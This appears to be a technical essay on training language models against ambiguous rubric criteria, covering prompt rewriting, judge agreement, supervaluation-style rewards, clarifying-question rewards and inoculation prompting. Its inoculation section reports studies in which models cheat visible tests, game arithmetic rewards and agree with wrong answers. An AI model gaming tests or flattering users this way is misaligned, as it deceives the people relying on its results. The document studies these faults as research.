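Some prompts allow so many good answers that any precise criterion would be arbitrary. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that a model wrote for the request "Create an Angular component" for editing a user profile. (Angular is a framework for building web applications.) One criterion required a method called `getErrorMessage()`. As with `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified, the request does not mention that name.

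One solution is to rewrite the prompt before writing the rubric. Four strong models answer the original prompt, and a language model extracts the key points from their answers. It then chooses one or two of these points and builds a scenario in which they are the only correct core answer. For a question about machine-learning trading, it chose the point that a model must not see future data during training. In the new prompt, a trader's model is 95% accurate on past prices but loses money in live trading, and the trader's software processes all the historical data before separating training data from test data. The criterion requires the answer to identify this leak of future information.

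Making a prompt more specific does not always make it easier to grade. Without key points, a model narrowed a question about safe testosterone levels to one about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so group normalisation would have given each answer an advantage of zero. With key points, the prompt became a case about a powerlifter with an unusually high test result, and on 10 of the 13 criteria some answers passed and others failed.

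Such criteria produce a training signal but may still be ambiguous. In another scenario, a manager responds to a complaint about blurry footage, and one criterion requires a full refund plus compensation for lost revenue. Two of four answers met this criterion. Unless the scenario rules out other remedies, such as filming again for free, the criterion may penalise a reasonable answer.

This is the only one of these repairs with a direct comparison of several rewriting methods. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on different versions of the prompts, with new rubrics for each, and tested it on ArenaHard, where a judge compares answers to difficult prompts:

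| Training prompts | Score on hard prompts |
|---|---|
| none (before reinforcement learning) | 71.0 |
| original prompts | 68.6 |
| reworded for clarity but not narrowed | 67.1 |
| scenarios without key points | 73.6 |
| scenarios built around key points | 76.5 |

Clearer phrasing alone did not help. Building scenarios around key points added 7.9 points over the original prompts, but that gain includes the effect of the new rubrics that the scenarios made possible.

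The wording of a criterion also affected agreement between judges. A judge can check "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" against the answer, but has to supply the science to apply "provides a scientifically accurate explanation". Four judges' average agreement with a reference judge (kappa) was 0.72 for criteria that contained the necessary facts and 0.61 for criteria that did not, though the second figure is based on only 59 verdicts.

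### Why the policy needs the frame too

Writing the frame into the grader's prompt makes the verdicts consistent, but the policy may still have to guess. Suppose a designer labels every criterion about left and right with the correct frame. Users meant the man's left in 60% of the conflict cases and the viewer's left in the other 40%. The grader sees the labels and never makes a mistake, while the policy sees only "put the bag to the left of the man". If nothing else in the prompts distinguishes the two groups, then

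best pass rate on conflict cases = share of the more common frame = 60%

Training cannot raise this limit, because the policy would have to give different answers to prompts that look the same. The checks on graders would not reveal the problem, since kappa could be 1 and repeated verdicts would never change. Adding "from the viewer's side" or "on his own left" to the instruction raises the limit to 100%.

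Telling only the grader which frame to use can work if the same frame applies to every item, because the policy can learn that frame from the rewards as a convention. However, the policy will then follow the convention even when a user means something else.

| Case | What the policy sees | Does it have the information it needs? |
|---|---|---|
| image-editing grader | the picture and the instruction | no, but it could learn the fixed rule from rewards |
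| beach description | the same text as the grader | yes for the towel's corners, where the text names the viewer |
| help with Spanish | the whole request, including the summary of the article | yes, it can infer the user's level |
| *QUBRIC*'s scenarios | the rewritten prompt, without the criteria | yes, if the scenario settles everything that the criteria require |
| *MetaRubric*'s revised criteria | the patient's question, without the criteria | only if the question shows that location matters and that asking is the right response |

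The policy needs whatever information a competent person would need to work out which reading applies. In most of these cases, it should not receive the rubric itself, because a list of required points would give away the answer.

### Rewriting criteria without human labels

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether language models can find and repair unclear criteria without help. They used five models as judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They tested them on three datasets that people had already graded. SummEval contains news summaries that experts scored on four qualities, HealthBench has physicians' verdicts on medical answers, and USR Topical-Chat has ratings of replies in conversations.

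An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, divided the summary and conversation rubrics into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were, for a total of 75 clauses. The judges applied the clauses to a fifth of the data, and the researchers ranked them by how often pairs of judges disagreed. The editor then rewrote the clauses with the most disagreement, using the disputed items and the judges' explanations but no human labels. It rewrote 23 clauses, and no more than half of the clauses for any one quality.

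Almost any edit that adds detail or examples might make judges agree more, so as a control, the editor used the same instructions to rewrite 23 other clauses, chosen at random from those not selected. Before the evaluation, Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses and tests in their own version-control system rather than an outside registry. They would count a change in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

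These are the changes after rewriting the contested clauses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Dataset | Alpha, against the original rubric | Alpha, against the control | Agreement with people, against the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
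| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows are not comparable. On SummEval, the judges agreed with each other more, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The control shows that it mattered which clauses the editor rewrote. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the test for an effect. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons.

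The null result on HealthBench is weak evidence, because the editor rewrote only five of its criteria, which covered 15% of the items. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting the control clauses, but the interval for each difference included zero.

Han and Kim point out that without human labels, the editor has no evidence of which reading the expert annotators used. For example, it might rewrite "fluent" to cover capital letters and spacing when the experts had considered only grammar. The judges would then agree with each other more often without getting any closer to the experts' labels.

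The study had no condition in which people chose the reading, so it does not show that rewriting fails in that case. It also did not train a policy, so it does not show how the rewritten clauses would work as rewards. The confidence interval for SummEval includes both a small gain and a small loss in agreement with the experts. Three of the five judges came from the same company as the editor, which may have made the editor's wording easier for them to interpret the same way.

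Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses mean. Similarly, the rubric authors in Mehta and colleagues' project grade a response by hand before trusting the judge. *MetaRubric*'s acceptance test compares each revision with a reference panel, so the test can only be as good as the panel's reading.

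A hand-graded pair of responses can also catch faults unrelated to the choice of reading. While preparing their experiment, Han and Kim tested a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting only of questions failed the criterion, but then marked it as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the response. Both judges had also passed a response that simply answered the user, so an author checking whether the two verdicts differed would have noticed the error.

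### What a fixed meaning can discard

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects to treating every disagreement as a fault in the wording. It uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate meanings and a language model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally debate and justify what such terms mean. Specifying whether "left" means the viewer's left or the man's left loses little, because neither reading is a value that people defend. But people can reasonably disagree about what counts as "harmful", "fair" or "hate speech".

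Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues in which several models judged scenarios using the written principles that Anthropic gives its models. The judges disagreed on 85% of the scenarios about what benefits humanity. One proposed remedy was to refine the rules until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects several defensible moral positions, and that agreement might be worse because it would create a false impression of consensus. On this view, higher agreement between judges, as measured by alpha, could mean that a rubric has hidden a dispute.

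The risks they describe include passing off a value judgment as a neutral fact and shifting decisions from accountable people to model developers. They also warn that an early interpretation can become entrenched, as when a model's labels for "toxic" posts become the accepted answers in a dataset. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often rewriting a criterion causes these harms.

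A grader has to apply some reading of "polite" even when the criterion doesn't define it, and leaving it undefined makes that reading harder to see and challenge. A written definition at least has an author who can explain and revise it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that models must often select one interpretation to be useful and that doing so is a concern only when it leads to one of the harms they describe.

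The reply fails if a model can be trained without judging answers on a single reading of the criterion. A grader can accept an answer that is right on either reading, and a designer can keep several readings in the training signal.

Choosing one meaning for a disputed term fails when a good answer should explain the disagreement. Suppose a user asks whether a school's admissions policy is fair. A criterion that requires the answer "yes, because the same rules apply to everyone" treats one view of fairness as the only correct one. The designer could instead require the answer to explain that fairness might mean treating everyone the same or allowing for differences between groups. That criterion is clear enough to grade and leaves the moral question open.

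Having to choose a reading to judge one item does not justify applying that reading everywhere. If a designer rewards formal emails because the client is elderly, mentioning that client in the prompt limits what the model learns to that situation.

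## How to train on targets that stay ambiguous

Designers can't always rewrite an ambiguous criterion. The people who labelled an old dataset may be unreachable, and users may mean different things by the same words without indicating which. Dropping such a criterion, as *RAR²* does with unreliable ones, also discards its correct verdicts. For example, a caption that puts the bag above the man's head is wrong in either frame, and training should still discourage it.

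### Penalising only what fails on every reading

One option is to penalise an answer only if it fails on every admissible reading. The logic comes from supervaluation, a theory that philosophers apply to vague words such as "tall". The line between tall and not tall could acceptably be drawn in many places. On this theory, "Ann is tall" is true if it is true for every acceptable line, false if it is false for every acceptable line, and neither otherwise. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) calls a sentence "supertrue" if it is true on every allowable interpretation.

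With frames in place of lines, the photograph of the bag and the man facing the camera gives these verdicts:

| Caption | Viewer's frame | Man's frame | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is left of the man | true | false | no |
| The bag is right of the man | false | true | no |
| The bag is beside the man | true | true | no |
| The bag is above the man's head | false | false | yes |

The grader has to apply one reading at a time to the whole answer. Suppose there is also a dog on the other side of the man, and the model writes "The bag and the dog are both left of the man." The viewer's frame makes the part about the bag true, and the man's frame makes the part about the dog true, but neither frame makes the whole sentence true. A grader that checked each part separately would let it pass. The reward should therefore be

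reward = highest value of P(whole answer, reading) over all admissible readings

"Left" is ambiguous here rather than vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness notes that a speaker can settle an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. Whoever captioned the photograph probably had one frame of reference in mind. The rule therefore handles the designer's ignorance of which one it was, and doesn't imply that the caption was neither true nor false.

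*Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (2020) covers a close counterpart in machine learning, where each example has a set of candidate labels that includes the right one. Training uses the smallest loss that any candidate would give, an idea that *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data* (2023) traces to an "optimistic superset loss" from 2014. Suppose the candidates are "left" and "right", and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.7, "right" 0.2 and "above" 0.1. The log loss is 0.36 for "left" and 1.61 for "right", so training uses 0.36 and makes "left" even more likely.

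In reinforcement learning, the rule removes the arbitrary penalties from the earlier coding example. Suppose the prompt is "remove the comments", and four answers remove them from the function, two remove them from the whole file and two break the code. If the test accepts either scope, the six working answers each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two that break the code get −1.73. The policy learns to avoid broken code, and the reward no longer favours one scope over the other.

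Under this rule, the policy may settle on whichever reading is easiest. A model that always uses the viewer's left passes every item, including those that also accept the man's left, so it never has to learn which way the man is facing. When the ambiguity is about scope, the easiest reading is often the narrowest, since cleaning one function takes less work than cleaning a file. The rule also can't detect a guess, because "left" and "right" both pass on a conflict case.

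More data of the same kind won't solve this. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) describes as very strong the field's usual "non-ambiguity assumption", which is roughly that the data must single out one answer. If one photograph had the candidate labels "cat" and "dog" and a near-identical one had "cat" and "horse", a model could infer "cat". But every conflict case about left and right has the same two candidates.

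The rule also requires someone to list the readings and a grader to check each answer under all of them. Cases where the readings conflict may need extra weight, because most datasets contain few of them. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* repeated ambiguous examples until there were three for every clear one, because the ambiguous ones were harder to learn from.

### Discounting doubtful negatives

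When nobody can list the readings for each item, a designer can estimate how likely it is that a supposed negative is true and reduce its penalty accordingly. Neau (2026), in *RelateAnything*, did this for a model that names the relation between two things in a picture, choosing from 19,103 phrases. If an annotator wrote that a man is "riding" a horse, "sitting on" is also true, but ordinary contrastive training would treat it as wrong. Neau's loss instead adds a term to the score of each competing phrase:

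adjusted score = score + log(1 − P(competing phrase is true, given the annotated one))

Suppose the comparison includes only "riding" and "sitting on", and the model gives them the same score. Without the discount, "sitting on" has half of the total weight and gets a downward push of 0.5. If there is a 90% chance that someone riding a thing is also sitting on it, the term is log 0.1, or −2.3, which cuts the weight of "sitting on" to a tenth. Its share and the push both fall to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09.

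The probabilities come mainly from 706,000 pairs of objects that had more than one annotation. If annotators often used two phrases for the same pair, both are probably true together. The estimate also uses the phrases' frequency and similarity in meaning, and corrects for the many true phrases that annotators leave out.

RelateAnything found 2.3 to 3.5 times as many relations as OvSGTR, the strongest comparable model, when every phrase counted equally. But it also used a new dataset, a new text encoder and a different design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the discount contributed.

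Neau's method always keeps the full penalty for opposites such as "left" and "right". This makes sense for the main training dataset, where a program checks left and right against the positions of the objects in the picture, so every example uses the viewer's frame of reference. The full penalty would be wrong for captions that mix frames.

Removing the exemption would not be enough. The discount would also have to depend on which way each person is facing, but the estimate uses only the two phrases, not the picture. If a third of the people in a dataset face the camera, "right" would keep two thirds of its weight in every picture captioned "left". That is too much when the man faces the camera, because "right" is then true in his frame, and too little when he has his back to it.

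### Keeping the spread of scores

A specification of tone often has too many possible readings to list. A designer can instead train a reward model to identify answers that people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference training ranks answers by Borda count, and proposed replacing it with distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one.

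In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. Training minimises the log loss on the annotators' choices. A second version predicts how likely each of several fixed scores is. In both, the spread represents differences caused by missing context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

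The designer can then reward an answer for its score in an unfavourable context. Suppose a brisk email has a mean score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a plain one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula predicts that 60% of annotators prefer the brisk email, because its mean is higher. But its 1st percentile, the score it would fall below in only 1% of contexts, is 1.5 − 2.33 × 2, or about −3.2. The plain email's 1st percentile is about −0.2, so a policy trained to maximise this percentile would write the plain email.

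Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels from their chatbot experiment. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from missing context. For the version with a mean and a standard deviation, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The method therefore detected that context was missing without being told which labels were which.

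The spread made no improvement until the researchers used it in the scoring:

| Reward model trained on the mixture | Scores the harmful response higher | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| mean and standard deviation, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| the same, scored by the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| fixed scores, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
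| the same, scored by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

These figures describe reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Caution suited this test because one side of the disagreement was about harm. If applied to every request, caution would favour bland answers, since a joke that most people enjoy and a few dislike has a wide spread. It also offers little help with left and right, because both answers in an evenly split conflict case have the same mean and spread.

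### Answering in each frame

A model can avoid choosing between two frames by giving an answer for each. For the photograph, it might write "The bag is on the viewer's left and the man's right." The grader then has two clear criteria instead of an ambiguous one.

*AlloEgo-VLM* trains image-language models to answer this way. The training set has about 4,000 examples, each with a picture, a question that names no frame, such as "Could you describe where the plant is located?", and an answer that covers both frames. The researchers built it as follows:

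1. GPT-4o drafted an answer that described the scene, the direction each object faced, and the relation between the objects in each frame.
2. Separate programs corrected the objects' positions in the picture and their order in depth.
3. People corrected the remaining errors, which mostly concerned the direction an object faced and the relation in its own frame. This produced about 500 examples.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a model on these examples, used it to write more, checked the results by hand and repeated the process for five rounds.

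The models were tested on 1,000 more examples that people had annotated, and GPT-4o scored each part of an answer from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 5.39 to 8.19 in the viewer's frame and from 4.16 to 6.25 in the object's frame, compared with the same model given a detailed prompt about frames. The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, improved in the object's frame (3.86 to 4.30) but got worse in the viewer's (4.89 to 4.36).

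A model that has to fill in a template may invent content for it. With fewer than 2,000 training examples, the models described objects that weren't in the picture. The trained models also tended to answer unrelated questions as if they were about space, so the researchers added a small classifier that applies the new training only to spatial questions.

An answer in both frames also takes the user longer to read, and it doesn't help when the model has to act. A robot looking for "the plant right of the sofa" can go to only one plant first.

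### Rewarding clarifying questions

If a model can act only once and has someone to ask, it can ask which reading they mean. Suppose a guess succeeds with probability q, and asking earns an average reward of r after any charge for the user's time. The policy gains from asking only when

r > q

For example, if the model succeeds 95% of the time after a reply and each question carries a penalty of 0.1, r is 0.85. Asking is better than guessing when users split 60/40 between two scopes, because the best guess scores only 0.6 on average, but it's worse when 90% of users mean the same thing. With hidden tests, r is usually zero because a question can't pass a test.

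Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for deciding when to ask and what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, scores the final answer from 0 to 1, then adds or subtracts a bonus that depends on whether annotators had labelled the question ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

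On an ambiguous question, this bonus makes asking for clarification worthwhile even if the final answer then scores almost 0.6 lower. By itself, the bonus would reward a useless clarifying question as much as a good one. CIGAsk therefore also rewards each clarifying question according to how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, within set limits. If a reply raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the reward is 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21.

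One test question asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, but the accompanying table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had been prompted, but not trained, to ask clarifying questions wrote "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the question, and the model gave the wrong number. The trained model asked "Which period are you asking about?" and answered correctly.

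On 1,952 questions about financial tables and text, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.581 before reinforcement learning, when it never asked for clarification. When trained with a reward only for the final answer, the model scored 0.683 and asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions.

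The model asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions, and only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, clarification was unnecessary in about 61% of the conversations where the model asked for it. Removing the reward for useful replies lowered the rate on clear questions to 16.7%, so that reward may have encouraged unnecessary questions. But when the starting model was Gemma 2 9B, the same method produced a model that asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones.

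CIGAsk needs labels for ambiguity and a user who answers accurately. When Li and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. In a small manual check, the weaker simulator replied consistently with the user's intent in only one of eight cases.

Questions can also be precise but impossible for the user to answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and had a model question a simulated user before a separate agent wrote the code. After supervised training, the model often asked about details already in the report or asked questions that would fit any bug. The researchers then rewarded it for avoiding both faults, for asking things the full report could answer, and for asking about the kinds of information that had helped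 the agent most. "Share the stack trace" is a good request by this standard, but few users could answer "What is the middleware execution order?"

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 22.4% | none |
| the model after supervised training | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| the model trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
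| the fully trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| nobody, but the agent saw the full report | 41.6% | none |

The trained model leads GPT-5 by just three of the 250 bugs, so its main advantage is that it asked fewer questions. Only 37% of its questions were answerable.

Models can also stop asking too soon. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid 1 to 15 details from image descriptions and rewarded a model for recovering them from a simulated user. With one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. When the model could choose when to stop, it asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details. In a study with 76 people,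 the trained model helped participants match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

When a model can't ask for clarification, it can decline to answer and explain what is unclear. Rewarding only the final answer is a poor way to teach this, because a model that missed the ambiguity gets the same reward as one that noticed it and guessed anyway. *HumblePRM* (2026) also rewards the steps of the model's reasoning. On 931 questions with ambiguous images, the trained model declined because of the ambiguity 61.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for its final decision and 48.7% for the untrained model. On clear images, models trained with the two kinds of reward performed about equally well.

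### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the designer knows which habit a flawed signal rewards but can't fix the signal. With inoculation prompting, the designer asks for that habit in the training prompt, then removes the request when people use the model. If a judge always rewards formal emails, the designer could add "Write very formally" to the training prompt. Because the instruction already makes the model formal, training puts less pressure on it to become formal in general.

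*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "explaining away" the habit. Suppose a model writes formal emails 20% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, and training raises the rate to 95%. Training without the instruction would have to raise the log-odds of a formal email by 4.3, while training with it would raise them by only 0.75. If all of that 0.75 carried over to prompts without the instruction, the model would write formally 35% of the time on those prompts, instead of 95%.

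*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in supervised fine-tuning on four known faults: writing code that works only on the visible test, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with wrong answers in mathematics, and giving toxic replies. Suitable prompts reduced all four. With two of the four prompts tried, a model trained entirely on solutions that cheated the visible test wrote more correct programs than it had before training. But small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

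Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems that they could pass by cheating. Two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never after it was removed. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection against reward hacking. Africa and Holmes also found that users could bring back bad behaviour by typing the training prompt. This would matter less for tone, because a user who asks for a formal email should get one.

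Researchers have tested inoculation on faults they knew about in advance, not on unstated frames. The closest test is by Bhalla and colleagues, who added traits including formality and cheerfulness to 5% of the prompts in a training set. Inoculation reduced the traits in preference training, but the researchers had planted them, so they knew what to ask for. In the restaurant reviews, prompts that described the misleading pattern precisely worked better than vague ones. No single instruction can describe what a grader rewards if the grader keeps switching between frames.

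A designer who doesn't know how a grader interpreted the specification may still know who graded the answer or under which guidelines. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds a label for the kind of evaluation to the training prompt, so that the model can learn how the evaluations differ. This method could suit a dataset with several groups of annotators, but the evidence so far comes from two small experiments that the paper describes as proofs of concept.

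### Choosing a method for three criteria

Suppose a designer has an old set of photographs with captions about left and right, and can't contact the caption writers. Where a person faces the camera, the designer should stop using captions with "left" and "right" swapped as hard negatives, but keep negatives that are false in both the viewer's frame and the person's. To prevent the model from adopting the viewer's left, the designer can fine-tune it on a smaller set of answers that state both frames. Inoculation would be a poor choice, because the captions don't all reward the same habit.

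Suppose the training data for tone compare replies to the person who deleted a folder but don't record who was asking. Annotators disagree about a joke but not about a plain reply, so the designer can keep the spread of each reply's scores and use the 1st percentile as its reward. Asking who the person is would rarely be worth their time. If the plain reply suits 90% of people and asking earns a reward of 0.85, the policy should just reply. The designer should limit this cautious scoring to support requests so that the model doesn't become as plain when someone wants a birthday poem.

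The scope of a request can be ambiguous. For example, when users ask a model to "remove the comments" in a long file, they split 60/40 on whether they mean one function or the whole file. It is better for the model to ask which they mean, because the question is easy to answer and a wrong guess may delete documentation. The training data should also include clear requests so that the model learns when not to ask. If training has no simulated user, the test can accept either scope and separately require the model to say which one it chose. This requirement is easy to check and lets users correct a wrong guess.

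### Checking conflict cases after training

Whichever method they choose, designers should set aside some cases where the readings conflict before training and score them separately. Each conflict case needs a matching control where the readings agree, such as the same man with his back to the camera, and a version that specifies the frame of reference. The grader should record which readings each answer satisfies instead of a single pass or fail. With 100 conflict cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

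The robot tests in *AlloEgo-VLM* show why the split matters. A simulated robot had to find objects from instructions such as "Find the table right of the wheelchair". If the reference object had a front, the correct reading took directions from that object's point of view. Training raised the average success rate from 57% to 78%. When a sofa, a chair or a person faced the robot, so that its point of view conflicted with the robot's, success rose from 13% to 80%. When a wheelchair faced away from the robot and the two points of view agreed, success fell from 100% to 50%. Each situation had only ten trials, but the average alone would have hidden both the larger gain where the points of view conflicted and the drop where they agreed.

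What counts as a warning sign depends on the training method:

| Training method | Warning sign on the held-out cases |
|---|---|
| penalise only what fails on every reading | nearly all answers use one frame, or single answers mix frames |
| discount doubtful negatives | errors increase on the controls, because the discount removed penalties that were correct |
| keep the spread and score cautiously | replies become equally plain even when the prompt names the reader |
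| answer in each frame | one of the two statements is no better than a guess |
| reward clarifying questions | the model asks about the controls almost as often as about the conflict cases |
| inoculation prompting | the habit remains after the designer removes the training prompt |

The versions that name the frame help distinguish a new default from a lost ability. If a model now reads "left of the man" in the viewer's frame but still gets "on the man's own left" right, it has only adopted a convention. If it used to get the second phrase right and no longer does, training has damaged its ability to use the man's frame, and clearer instructions from users won't restore it.
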